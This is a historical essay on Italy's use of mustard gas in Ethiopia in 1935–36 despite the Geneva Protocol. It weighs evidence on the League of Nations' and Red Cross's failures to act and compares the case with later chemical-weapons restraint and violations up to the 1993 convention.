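# Italy's use of mustard gas in Ethiopia despite the Geneva Protocol, and the limits of bans without enforcement

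## The 1925 ban and Italy's use of gas in 1935–36

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Ten years later, Italy invaded Ethiopia and dropped mustard gas on soldiers and civilians there, although both countries had joined the treaty. Mustard gas (sulphur mustard) is an oily liquid that blisters the skin, eyes and lungs and stays dangerous on the ground for days. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, had already found Italy to be the aggressor, but it stopped neither the gas attacks nor the conquest. The case raises the question of how much a ban is worth if it rests on a promise alone, with no inspectors and no agreed penalty. Proposals to ban particular uses of artificial intelligence raise the same question today.

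### What the Protocol forbade and what it left legal

The Protocol is barely a page long. Its parties accepted a ban on the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of "analogous liquids, materials or devices", and extended the ban to bacteriological warfare. The ban covered only use, so a party could still research war gases, manufacture them, fill bombs with them, store them, sell them and ship them abroad. According to *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty had no verification mechanism and compliance was purely voluntary. The Protocol created no body to investigate alleged gas attacks and set no penalty for using gas.

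Zanders, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces the Protocol to a conference on the arms trade, where the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting war gases. Other delegates objected that states with a chemical industry could still make gas, while states without one could no longer buy it. Many of the chemicals also had ordinary industrial uses, and the Soviet Union was not at the conference. Italy's delegate, General de Marinis, argued that a trade ban mattered far less than a general undertaking not to use gas. The final text included the undertaking but not the export ban.

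The ban was also conditional. The parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", which Zanders reads as contractual language. On that reading, a party owed nothing to a state outside the treaty, to a colony or to insurgents, and it could answer with gas if an enemy used gas first. Many governments put this in writing when they joined. Mattioli, in *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt*, a 2003 study of the Italian gas war, counts 17 states that had reserved the right to retaliate by the end of 1935, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union. In effect, the ban became a promise not to use gas first. The governments' caution is understandable, since the treaty offered a victim no other protection against a state that broke it.

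Italy ratified the Protocol on 3 April 1928 and, according to Mattioli, made no reservation. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, found no sign of a reservation by Ethiopia either. Sources disagree on the date Ethiopia joined. Mattioli gives 18 September 1935, Grip and Hart give 20 September, and the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, gives 7 October. Under the Protocol's text, which Refworld reproduces, an accession takes effect when the French government notifies the other parties. That may explain the different dates, though this is a guess. All three dates are more than two months before the first mustard attack.

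Ethiopia was almost certainly a party to the Protocol when the war began, although the third volume of the 1970s study of chemical and biological warfare by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, states that the Protocol did not formally apply because Ethiopia had not yet joined. *Das Kriegsrecht im italienisch-abessinischen Krieg* (von Nostitz-Wallwitz, 1936), a German legal study, lists the Protocol among the few treaties on warfare that both sides had ratified when the fighting began. In *The Secretary of State to the Minister Resident in Ethiopia (Engert)*, US Secretary of State Hull (1936) also treated both countries as parties, and added that the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol, was scarcely in a position to offer its good offices. Italy itself argued in April 1936 about what the Protocol allowed, without claiming that it was irrelevant.

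### The gas campaign

Italy, under the dictator Benito Mussolini, already held Eritrea to the north of Ethiopia and Somalia to the south-east. On 3 October 1935 its troops invaded Ethiopia without declaring war. They took several northern towns within weeks, then stalled south of Makale. In November, as mild League sanctions came into force, Mussolini replaced his cautious commander with Marshal Pietro Badoglio. Emperor Haile Selassie's army counter-attacked in mid-December, but by early May 1936 the Italians had defeated it and occupied the capital, Addis Ababa. Italy then annexed the country. Sources disagree on the size of the armies. Grip and Hart give about 110,000 Italian soldiers and some 800,000 Ethiopians. Mattioli gives 330,000 soldiers from Italy in May 1936, plus 87,000 colonial troops, and perhaps 250,000 Ethiopians. The estimate of 250,000 deserves more trust than that of 800,000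 because it comes from Giorgio Rochat, one of the Italian historians whose archival work underlies Mattioli's account.

Italy's plans for the attack included gas from the start. In his memorandum of 30 December 1934, which fixed the date of the attack, Mussolini called for absolute superiority in artillery and gas. Early in 1935 Italy developed a new mustard bomb, the C.500.T, for East African conditions, and its forces built depots for thousands of gas bombs near Asmara and Mogadishu. These preparations did not break the Protocol, but they weaken Italy's later claim that the gas was a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, because they came before the war in which Italy said those atrocities took place.

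The first gas attacks hit the valley of the Takkaze, a river near the Eritrean border. The first volume of SIPRI's study relies on accounts from foreign doctors, ambulance units and newspaper correspondents, and on Ethiopian communiqués. These sources indicate that Italian aircraft began with tear-gas grenades in December 1935 and switched to mustard bombs before the end of the month. Mattioli dates the first mustard bombs to 22 December, when troops under the Ethiopian commander Ras Immirù were about to cross the river. Two days later, three bombers gassed the village of Areri on the southern front, along with its cattle and camels.

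In 1965 Ras Immirù told the historian Angelo Del Boca that aircraft had dropped strange barrels, which burst on the ground and in the water and spilled a colourless liquid. He said that several hundred of his men developed blisters on their bare feet, hands and faces, and that others died in agony after drinking from the river. He may have compressed events that took some hours, since mustard blisters do not appear at once, but his account matches the injuries that foreign doctors were treating a few weeks later.

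Accounts differ on why Italy turned to gas at that moment. SIPRI thought the first attacks were probably experiments, because the orders Badoglio printed in his memoirs suggest his forces could have coped without chemicals. But a general's memoirs are poor evidence of whether his forces needed gas. Mattioli describes a real crisis, in which one Italian division retreated 60 kilometres, and Badoglio asked for reinforcements and considered massing his whole force at the Eritrean border. On 28 December Mussolini authorised him by telegram to use any gas, even on a vast scale.

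As the campaign went on, the Italians found more uses for mustard. SIPRI identifies three military purposes:

- Guarding the flanks of advancing columns. Strips of contaminated ground on either side of a road made ambushes harder, protected the long supply lines and pushed Ethiopian troops towards a frontal fight. Gas on the mountainsides also saved the Italians from having to post men on every height.
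- Disrupting communication centres. The main target was Korem, the hub of the Ethiopians' northern communications. The Ethiopian government reported gas attacks there on three days in March 1936 and four in April.
- Breaking up armies in retreat. Once an Ethiopian assault had failed, aircraft attacked the withdrawing men with mustard, high explosive and machine guns, so that the army would not re-form.

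SIPRI argues that mustard acts too slowly to stop an advance, while Mattioli holds that it stopped the December offensive. They can both be partly right, because soldiers who cross a poisoned ford can fight on for some hours, but a commander who knows the ford is poisoned has to find another. SIPRI's list has a more serious gap, since all three of its purposes are military. Mattioli adds the deliberate poisoning of rivers, watering places and herds to terrorise civilians and destroy their livelihood, a method he associates above all with General Rodolfo Graziani on the southern front.

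Few armies of the time were worse equipped to face mustard gas. Most Ethiopian soldiers had no protective suits and went barefoot or in sandals, in light clothing that left skin bare, so walking over contaminated ground could injure them. The Imperial Guard had some hastily bought gas masks, but these gave poor protection against a liquid that penetrates rubber and does much of its harm through the skin. Civilians had no masks, shelters or training in what to avoid. Ethiopia's few anti-aircraft batteries could not stop Italian pilots from choosing their height and returning the next day. Ethiopia also had no gas with which to retaliate, and because the Geneva Protocol worked as a promise not to use gas first, retaliation was the main thing an attacker had to fear.

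### Sprayers, shells and the date of the last attack

The best-known image of the campaign comes from Haile Selassie's speech to the League in June 1936. He said that the bombs had done little harm, but that from the end of January groups of up to eighteen aircraft fitted with sprayers had drenched people, cattle, lakes and pastures in a deadly rain. SIPRI accepted this, explaining that the early bombs contaminated a circle of only 10 or 20 metres and left visible fragments that warned people away, whereas spray covered too wide an area to escape. Casualties rose steeply once spraying began, and by March several ambulance units were each treating a hundred or more gas cases a day. Grip and Hart write that bombs caused most of the gas casualties, but their claim is poorly supported because SIPRI calls the bombs rather ineffective on the page they cite.

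The archival historians reject the accounts of sprayers. Mattioli, following Rochat, calls them a stubborn legend, and Del Boca, who had once taken the Ethiopian descriptions literally, later agreed. The C.500.T bomb may explain what the witnesses saw. It weighed 280 kilograms, of which 212 were mustard, and a time fuse burst it 250 metres above the ground. A fine rain then fell over an ellipse 500 to 800 metres long and 100 to 200 metres wide, and someone underneath would have had no reason to think it came from a bomb. The timing also fits. The air force dropped at least 972 of these bombs on the northern front up to 29 March 1936, 793 of them in January and February, when the emperor said the spraying had begun. The doctors' reports of injuries hold whether the mustard came from sprayers or bombs.

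The sources differ on whether Italian artillery fired chemical shells. SIPRI believed that Italy delivered gas only from the air, but a 1941 US War Department intelligence bulletin, which Grip and Hart summarise, mentions 105-millimetre shells filled with mustard and with diphenylchloroarsine, an irritant that contains arsenic. Mattioli knows of one case, the bombardment of the mountain Amba Aradam in February 1936, when Italian guns fired 1,367 arsenic shells in three days. The guns therefore did fire chemical shells, but the archival work does not support the claim that they fired mustard.

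SIPRI, and Grip and Hart after it, place the last recorded attacks in April 1936. Their evidence comes largely from foreign doctors and journalists on the Ethiopian side, which collapsed within weeks. Italian files record later attacks. According to Mattioli, the air force dropped between 7 and 38 C.500.T bombs every month up to November 1936, and attacks on resistance fighters went on into 1939. In the "colonial police operations" after the annexation, it used about 350 more of these bombs and 200 filled with arsenic compounds.

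### Quantities, casualties and military effect

The American bulletin of 1941 gives the most precise-looking figures, 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 arsenic bombs, but they are among the least reliable. They are based on information compiled by the British War Office and on a report that the bulletin does not name. If all 4,336 mustard bombs had been the large type, they would have held more than 900 tonnes of mustard. Mattioli puts all the chemical agents that Italy used in the main phase of the war at about 300 tonnes, and only 3,300 of the large bombs ever reached East Africa. The American count can be right only if most of the bombs were small. Mattioli also urges caution about the archival tallies, because they depend on what the Italian military recorded and kept. They are best read as minimums.

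The usual figure for gas casualties, 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties, comes from a 1962 Soviet work. SIPRI repeats it without explaining how that work arrived at it. The total also looks doubtful, because the Ethiopian government in 1946 put military and civilian deaths up to May 1936 at 275,000. Neither side kept reliable statistics. Haile Selassie spoke of tens of thousands killed by mustard gas, while Del Boca estimated that gas bombing killed several thousand people up to the end of April 1936, a figure Mattioli adopts. Mustard gas blinds and maims many more people than it kills, so several thousand dead is compatible with 15,000 or more injured.

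SIPRI concluded that gas probably shortened the war but did not seriously affect the outcome, and Mattioli agrees that Italy would have won anyway. Some of the writers SIPRI surveys thought gas was decisive. They argued that Italy, under pressure from sanctions, had to win before the summer rains halted the fighting, and that only gas could break Ethiopian resistance in time. One of them reckoned that it shortened the war by nine months or more. SIPRI replied that this overrates the sanctions, and that Italy brought gas in step by step as it met stiffer resistance than it had expected, which does not look like a desperate attempt to beat the rains. Mattioli also points out that even with gas the Italians never controlled the whole country, but that shows the limits of the occupation and is weak evidence about the campaign of early 1936.

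SIPRI's position is stronger because Italy controlled the air and had an advantage in modern weapons. SIPRI says Italy would have reached Addis Ababa sooner or later unless outside powers did much more to stop it. Nine more months of war would have given those powers more time to decide whether to act.

Italy denied the first press reports of gas. The regime forbade Italian war correspondents to mention it, and Grip and Hart report that Italian forces sometimes made captured foreign medical staff sign statements that the accusations were false. By April 1936 the official line had shifted. Von Nostitz-Wallwitz observed that Italy, in its notes to the League, neither admitted nor denied using gas but defended a right to use it in reprisal. SIPRI took that defence as an implicit confession. Del Boca published his history of the war in 1965, drawing on Italian documents and interviews with men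 from both sides, but the Italian state did not officially acknowledge its use of chemical weapons in Ethiopia until 1996.

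## The case that the ban failed because nobody enforced it

Italy faced almost no consequences for its gas war beyond bad publicity. The sanctions already in force against it did not get tougher when it began dropping mustard bombs, and Britain kept its ambassador in Rome. After the Second World War, Ethiopia filed charges against Marshal Badoglio that included the use of gas. The charges survive in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Charges Against War Criminals*, but no court ever tried him. On this reading, a ban that rests on a promise alone holds only while governments see little to gain by breaking it. In December 1935 Italy saw something to gain, Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, and the Protocol did not oblige any other country to act.

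This argument is persuasive, but it leaves open why nobody enforced the ban. If the law was unclear, Italy should have had a plausible defence. If the facts were unclear, the League should have acted once it had good evidence. If governments were unwilling to impose a penalty, clear law and good evidence would have changed little. The League's record fits this last explanation best, though doubt about the facts did cause delay.

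### Italy's claim of reprisal

A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act of war that a state claims is lawful because it answers an enemy's illegal act. Italy made this claim to the Committee of Thirteen, the League Council without Italy and Ethiopia. Italy accused Ethiopian forces of torturing and beheading prisoners, mutilating the wounded and the dead, killing non-combatants and systematically firing dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. It added that nothing in the Protocol took away the general right of reprisal.

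Italy's argument that its use of gas was a lawful reprisal had some basis. SIPRI's *The customary prohibition of CBW*, part of the third volume of its study, accepts that the Protocol does not address reprisals. Some of Italy's accusations were also true, since Grip and Hart find that both armies committed atrocities. But a lawful reprisal has to aim at making the enemy stop its violation, and has to bear some relation to it in kind and degree. Months of mustard attacks on villages, rivers and herds are hard to understand as a way of getting Ethiopian soldiers to treat prisoners better.

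SIPRI also argues that other governments' reservations about answering gas with gas would have been nearly pointless if any war crime already released them from the ban. It admits that this inference is not conclusive, because governments sometimes write reservations out of excess caution. It has better evidence from the Disarmament Conference, a few years before the war, where a good number of states opposed using gas even in answer to gas. Those that wanted to keep the option spoke of collective measures after an impartial investigation, and nobody argued for gas as a punishment for other crimes.

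According to Hansard (1936), Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the House of Commons on 22 April that the Committee of Thirteen had rejected Italy's claim and informed it that the alleged atrocities could not justify gas. Eden also thought it important to distinguish individual acts of barbarism from the alleged actions of a high command. Portugal's delegate went further and condemned the use of gas whatever the reason given. Italy replied that no League body had the authority to interpret the Protocol. SIPRI thinks Italy was right about that, but the Committee's members included parties to the Protocol, who were entitled to say how they understood it.

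The dates weaken Italy's claim of reprisal even more. *Force versus law*, Baudendistel's 1998 article on the Red Cross and the gas war, lists the reasons Mussolini gave when he authorised gas. On 27 October 1935 he authorised it as a last resort to overcome enemy resistance, and on 16 December for "supreme reasons of defence". He first cited the enemy's methods of war on 28 December. By 9 January 1936 he was authorising gas "in case of necessity". Baudendistel calls the reprisal justification "a pure lie".

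The atrocity Italy publicised most was the killing of Tito Minniti, an airman whom Ethiopians captured on the southern front and killed on 26 December. Italian aircraft had dropped mustard gas on the Takkaze four days before his death and on the southern village of Areri two days before it, so his death cannot explain those attacks. It may explain why Mussolini changed his wording on 28 December, but the timing alone does not prove that.

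Italy used the same excuse for other attacks. On 30 December its aircraft bombed a Swedish Red Cross ambulance in the south, killing more than two dozen patients. In its communiqués, Italy described the raid as a reprisal for the beheading of a prisoner. Sweden protested that no such reason could justify an attack on an ambulance. The Italian Foreign Ministry replied that the aircraft had been bombing nearby tents in response to the beheading and had hit the ambulance by accident.

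### What Geneva knew, and when

On 30 December 1935, about a week after the first mustard bombs, Haile Selassie telegraphed an official complaint to the League that Italy had used poison gas in the Takkaze region on the 23rd. On 1 January he reported a gas attack on his southern army. The Committee of Thirteen's chairman, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, did not refer Ethiopia's complaints to Italy until 23 March, twelve weeks after the first.

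For much of that time the League had little more than Ethiopia's word, and it was reasonable to want confirmation. Foreign witnesses were already treating the injured, but their accounts took a long time to reach the League. Brophil (1936), in *Death from the Ethiopian Sky*, wrote that his Ethiopian Red Cross ambulance received its first mustard victims in the last week of December. The head of the same ambulance, a Dr Schuppler, reported treating about 15 people, including two children, after an attack on 14 January, but his statement is dated April. The Ethiopian Red Cross sent a long memorandum about Italian violations to the International Red Cross on 2 March, but the League did not circulate it until 14 April, according to the covering note in the League of Nations' *Communication from the Ethiopian Delegation Transmitting a Memorandum* (1936).

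By then the gas had become a political issue in Britain. On 30 March, according to Hansard, two members of the Commons asked what the government would do about it, and one cited the date Italy had ratified the Protocol. Lord Mottistone doubted that anyone would waste a good bomb on the wounded, but said he would "part company with the Italian High Command" if the gas reports were true. TIME's *Dew of Death* quoted him and a British Red Cross officer in Addis Ababa, who reported that his unit had treated 3,000 gas cases in March and that about 60 of them had died.

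On 8 April the British delegation gave the Committee of Thirteen a note on the medical evidence. John Melly, head of the British ambulance, had treated about a hundred serious mustard cases in the first three days of March and had photographs of the burns. His colleague J. W. S. Macfie had treated several hundred men, women and children. A Norwegian ambulance had reported 21 casualties from a single bomb. According to the note, Marcel Junod, an International Red Cross delegate, had also seen gas at Korem and sent his headquarters a report. The Committee appointed a group of jurists the same day, according to *Geneva Committee*, a newspaper report from that week.

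The jurists worked from documents. They listed Ethiopia's allegations separately from the evidence from other sources, and nobody went to Ethiopia to check. On 18 April the Committee invited governments to send more information so that it could finish the analysis and decide what to do next. Four days later an MP asked Eden whether there was already enough evidence that Italy had used gas. Eden called that "a matter of opinion" and said the Committee had to be certain of its sources, although his own government had supplied the doctors' evidence two weeks before. Another MP asked whether the reports and resolutions were "an adequate substitute for gas masks". Eden expected results by 11 May, but Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May.

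Other governments showed little interest in investigating. On 4 May the Swedish foreign minister, Rickard Sandler, wrote to the League that Sweden, whose ambulance Italy had bombed, had received information pointing to the use of gas but "has not felt called upon to open an enquiry".

Doubt about the facts therefore delayed the League by about three months, which included the period of heaviest bombing. It is much harder to show that the doubt deprived Ethiopia of any help, because the League took no new measure against Italy even after it had the doctors' evidence and the Committee had rejected Italy's excuse.

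### The silence of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Swiss organisation that assists victims of war, was the body best placed to settle the question. It had delegates in Ethiopia and received reports from ambulances there. The League's secretary-general asked for its evidence on 8 April 1936, and the ICRC refused the next day. According to *Peace Hopes*, a newspaper report of the Committee's meeting, the ICRC was conducting its own inquiry and said it could not hand over documents for another that covered some of the same facts. It offered to send a mission to Ethiopia to watch for violations. According to Baudendistel, the ICRC's inquiry arose from each side's accusations that the other was misusing the Red Cross emblem.

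Madariaga asked again on 18 April. Max Huber, the ICRC's president, refused again on the 24th, this time arguing that the League was a political organisation that had taken sides by imposing sanctions on Italy. In Britain, The Spectator's *Red Cross and League* called the first refusal "surprising and discreditable", and argued that publicity was the ICRC's only power against breaches of the laws of war, whereas the League had others. After the second refusal, the magazine urged the national Red Cross societies to protest.

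In July Miss Odier, a member of the ICRC, asked her colleagues how they could reconcile a duty of silence with a duty to speak for the human conscience. Huber answered that they had kept silent because they did not know the truth. This is difficult to accept, because Junod had been at Korem on 17 and 18 March with Carl Gustaf von Rosen, the pilot of the Ethiopian Red Cross plane. Von Rosen described patches of ground covered in mustard and several hundred people with burns, most of them civilians. Etienne Clouzot, the head of the ICRC's secretariat, still doubted that Italy was using gas, although Baudendistel found that Clouzot had access to all the first-hand news from the field.

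The ICRC had a better argument about its role. In January, according to a telegram in the files of the US State Department, its officials considered Italy's complaints about atrocities and dum-dum bullets outside their competence because the Hague Convention governed such matters. Gas was also a question of how armies fight, so the same reasoning could have covered it. But the ICRC's silence in 1936 was a choice, since it had publicly appealed to the belligerents to give up poison gas in February 1918, and in 1967 it twice publicly condemned the use of gas in Yemen. Baudendistel's *Between Bombs and Good Intentions*, a book-length study of the ICRC in this war, attributes the silence partly to colonial attitudes. Most of the ICRC's members probably shared the common belief that Africans needed a European master. Baudendistel concedes that they seldom said so openly, so the effect on particular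 decisions is hard to measure.

An ICRC statement in April would have carried great authority and might have embarrassed governments that preferred to wait. But it would have given the League little new information, because the British note had already reported what Junod saw.

### Sanctions for the invasion, none for the gas

The League's penalty on paper was for starting a war, not for using gas. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its obligations was "deemed to have committed an act of war" against all the others. They were supposed to cut off trade and financial relations with it at once, and the Council could recommend military force. In 1921 the League's Assembly softened this by accepting that each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred and that members could apply economic pressure in stages.

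In October 1935, within days of the invasion, the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty states agreed to impose sanctions, which took effect on 18 November. These states stopped selling arms to Italy, lending to it and buying its goods. They also stopped exporting certain materials to it, including rubber, tin, aluminium and several metals used in steel alloys. The export ban did not cover oil, coal or steel, and the Suez Canal stayed open to Italian ships.

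The first mustard bombs fell about five weeks after the sanctions began. The League was therefore already punishing Italy for the invasion when Italy started using gas. Mussolini could assume that gas would bring no further penalty, and it brought none. A threat to add oil to the sanctions if Italy used gas would have changed that calculation, but no government made one.

An oil embargo was the sanction most likely to hurt Italy. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying in 1938 that one would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. This is a second-hand memory of a boast made after victory, so it deserves some caution. The United States, the largest oil producer, was outside the League and might have made up part of the shortfall. Still, the Italian army depended on trucks and aircraft and could not have ignored the threat.

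Closing the Suez Canal would have been more drastic, since almost all of Italy's men and supplies passed through it. Ethiopia told the League that the cargo between late June and late December 1935 included 45 tons of mustard gas, 265 tons of asphyxiating gas and 7,483 gas bombs, and that another ship carried 4,700 gas bombs through on 4 January 1936. The League's jurists recorded these figures only as allegations. Britain, whose forces controlled the area, had a legal reason not to close the canal, because an 1888 international convention required it to stay open in war as well as in peace. Closing it might also have meant war with Italy.

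Britain and France held back mainly because, as Grip and Hart explain, they saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. In December 1935 their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia in return for peace. The plan leaked, the outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign, and Eden replaced him. The outcry and resignation are the best evidence that public anger could move the British government, and so that earlier proof that Italy was using gas might have mattered. But in March 1936, as the medical reports were accumulating, German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland, and France became even less willing to quarrel with Italy.

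Baudendistel adds that many governments had never intended to apply the Covenant strictly for Ethiopia's sake. They had designed collective security for Europe, where the war in Africa now threatened to upset relations. Grip and Hart also point to the League's practice of deciding by consensus. That explains less, because the other members could have gone further without Italy if they had wanted to. About fifty states had imposed sanctions without Italy's consent, and on 20 April the other Council members accepted a resolution on the war despite Italy's vote against it.

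Eden's answers in the Commons on 22 April show how little Britain wanted to enforce the ban. He declined to withdraw the ambassador, saying Britain preferred to act through the League. He saw no "useful purpose" in expelling Italy from the League, and he declined to say whether there would be further sanctions. He said the existing ones were becoming "increasingly severe".

Haile Selassie went into exile in May and addressed the League Assembly in Geneva on 30 June. He described the gas attacks at length, but his main charge was against the League. Its members had promised under Article 16 to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but had let Italy carry troops and weapons through the Suez Canal. He argued that the issue was wider than Ethiopia because it concerned the value of promises made to small states, and ended by asking what answer he should take back to his people. The Assembly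 refused his request for a loan and on 4 July recommended an end to sanctions, which members lifted on 15 July while Italian aircraft were still dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian resistance fighters.

The sanctions complicate the argument that the ban failed for lack of a penalty clause. The rule against aggression had such a clause and the facts of the invasion were never in doubt, yet the League stopped short of the measures most likely to work. A similar clause in the Protocol would have depended on the same governments to enforce it.

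### The machinery that governments had already discussed

The Protocol's weaknesses were known before the war. The Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, set up a special committee on chemical, incendiary and bacterial weapons. The committee's first report, the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), followed the conference's decision to consider banning whole types of weapon. In November 1932 the conference's steering body sent the committee a further questionnaire. The committee's reply covered what should happen after a breach: helping the victim protect itself against gas, making the guilty state unable or unwilling to continue, the technical side of reprisals, and applying penalties quickly once the facts were established.

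A British draft treaty of March 1933 included much of this. It would have banned preparations for chemical warfare as well as its use, and given a permanent commission the job of investigating alleged attacks. Germany walked out of the conference that October, and by the summer of 1934 the talks had collapsed without a treaty.

Such a commission might have confirmed the use of mustard gas in Ethiopia in January 1936, before most of the large bombs were dropped, and Eden could not then have called its use a matter of opinion in April. But the commission would have reported to the governments that had kept oil off the sanctions list.

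## The case that the ban still restrained states and grew stronger

After Ethiopia, many people expected gas in the next European war. Britain had handed out about 38 million gas masks by September 1939, and the main powers built up stocks far larger than what Italy had shipped to Africa. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not have. Yet Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States hardly used gas against one another on the battlefield in nearly six years of war, even though both sides burned cities and sank passenger ships. The Protocol was no stronger than in 1935, and the United States had still not ratified it. If Ethiopia shows that a ban without enforcement is worthless, then something other than the ban must explain this restraint.

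### Why the armies of 1939–45 left their gas in storage

Price and Tannenwald quote the usual list of reasons in *Norms and Deterrence*. Each side had warned that it would answer gas with gas, the armed forces were not ready to use it, and governments felt some abhorrence of it, which public opinion and the Protocol reinforced. Other writers add that gas was worth little against troops with masks and protective clothing. The political scientist Richard Price is the best-known defender of the view that a taboo explains much of the restraint, by which he means a widely shared belief that chemical weapons are illegitimate whatever their military value.

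Fear of retaliation is the best-documented explanation. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military staff to study drenching German cities with gas, and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against it because Germany would retaliate and because gas would achieve less than ordinary bombing. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not overcome the churchmen and the soldiers at once. Moral revulsion is even less likely to explain the restraint of Germany, which murdered millions of people with gas in its death camps.

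Price and Tannenwald answer that fear of retaliation itself needs explaining, because governments bombed cities knowing that the enemy would bomb theirs, yet they dreaded gas more than incendiaries. They argue that decades of diplomacy had already set gas apart as a weapon that states might agree not to use. Armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming standard equipment. This is a good explanation of why states treated gas differently from other weapons, but it does not show that they would have refrained from using it without large stocks of gas on both sides.

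Price and Tannenwald's best evidence comes from the Pacific, where American troops fought Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. Gas would have been very effective there. Price and Tannenwald overstate their case when they say the Americans faced no threat of retaliation, because Japan had some gas and Germany could have retaliated in Europe until it surrendered in May 1945. But even after that, the United States did not use gas on Okinawa, where fighting continued until late June. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first, so the United States had made much the same commitment as the countries that had joined the Protocol, though it had not joined itself.

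The caves also count against the idea that gas did not work well enough. Masks made it less useful against a modern army, which helps explain why few generals pressed for it. But masks gave much less protection to men trapped underground or civilians in a city. Price and Tannenwald add that military establishments often judged gas useful and never agreed that it was not.

### Victims who could not retaliate

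Japan's war in China is the closest parallel to Ethiopia. Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. From 1937 its army used tear gas and vomiting agents against Chinese troops, and later mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent. China had joined the Protocol, but it had few masks and almost no ability to retaliate with gas. In May 1938 the League Council declared that international law condemned the use of gas, and asked governments for information. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate if Japan continued. Japan never used gas against American forces on a scale close to its use in China.

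If states held back mainly because they feared retaliation, an attacker should use gas whenever it helps and the victim has none. Italy and Japan both did. Japan is especially strong evidence because the same army used gas against the Chinese but not against the Americans. If states held back mainly because gas had limited military value, attackers should still use it against soldiers without protection, which also fits both cases. A taboo that worked on its own should have protected Ethiopians and Chinese as well as Americans, but it failed to protect the first two.

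Price and Tannenwald respond that the taboo grew up among states that called themselves civilised, and was weaker outside that group. Italy argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. During the American debate on ratifying the Protocol, Senator David Reed objected that it would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race" it fought. These statements show that the prejudice was real, but its effect is hard to separate from that of fear of retaliation, because the peoples whom Europeans called uncivilised usually had no gas of their own.

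Wars in which the stronger side could have used gas without fear of retaliation, but did not, would be better evidence that the ban restrained states. Price and Tannenwald cite Spain, Korea, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Several of these are poor examples. The United States used tear gas and herbicides on a huge scale in Vietnam, French units pumped irritant gas into caves in Algeria, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of chemical attacks in Afghanistan. Korea is a better example, although the Soviet Union, which had gas, supported North Korea.

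The taboo explains how violators behaved better than it explains their choice of victim. In 1915 Germany defended chlorine as no crueller than shellfire, but Italy in 1936 and Iraq in the 1980s never argued that gas was humane. They denied using it, then made excuses. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price suggests that states that would not admit to using gas helped to keep its use abnormal. That did not help the men who crossed the Takkaze, but it let later governments keep treating each gas attack as a breach of the rule.

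### How violations came to support the rule

The ban on gas had itself grown out of weak promises. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned gas shells that nobody had yet developed, and Price and Tannenwald think delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. In 1922 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, got a total ban on gas into a treaty, although a committee of experts wanted to treat gas like any other weapon. That treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

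On 5 December 1966 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to observe the Protocol's principles strictly and condemned any action contrary to them. The vote was 91 to none, with 4 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, nine years before it ratified the Protocol. The resolution was not binding, but lawyers could cite it as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. SIPRI's *CBW and the Law of War* (1973) describes customary law as rules that states regard as binding and generally follow.

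SIPRI argued that condemned violations of a customary rule can reaffirm it rather than weaken it. The Committee of Thirteen treated Italy's use of gas as a breach, and even Italy claimed only an exception. The argument is sound as law, and it matters because a customary rule would protect a people whose government had never joined the Protocol. It is much weaker as evidence that the ban worked. A government can condemn a gas attack without giving anything up, and if every condemned attack counts in the rule's favour, no number of them could count against it.

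The 1966 vote also hid a disagreement about which chemicals the Protocol covered. In 1969 the Assembly declared that the ban included tear gas and herbicides, but this time the vote was 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, and the United States voted against.

Condemnation had little effect in Yemen, where Egypt, a party to the Protocol, intervened in a civil war in the 1960s. The ICRC, which had stayed silent about Ethiopia in 1936, sent doctors to a bombed village in May 1967 and publicly protested against the use of gas. Egypt denied using gas, and the United Nations sent no investigators. Witnesses reported further attacks that summer.

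Iraq, also a party, used mustard gas and then nerve agents in its war with Iran between 1980 and 1988. The UN Secretary-General sent specialists to Iran in March 1984, and they confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun that month. The Security Council condemned the attacks but did not name Iraq until 1986. It imposed no sanctions, since the major powers did not want Iran to win. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of people. That July, according to Price and Tannenwald, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas by telling his critics that they lived "on a civilized continent".

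Iraq is strong evidence that better fact-finding alone would not have saved Ethiopia. Governments did take some more modest steps. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, an online teaching text, traces the Australia Group to 1985, after the UN had confirmed Iraq's attacks. Its members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical weapons, which loosely resemble the export ban that Burton had proposed in 1925. In November 1987 the General Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to investigate any member state's report of a chemical or biological attack. This gave the Protocol a standing fact-finding procedure 62 years after it was signed.

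### What the 1993 treaty added

Iraq's attacks also gave new urgency to slow talks on banning the weapons themselves. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1992, governments began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It has 193 parties, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out its inspections.

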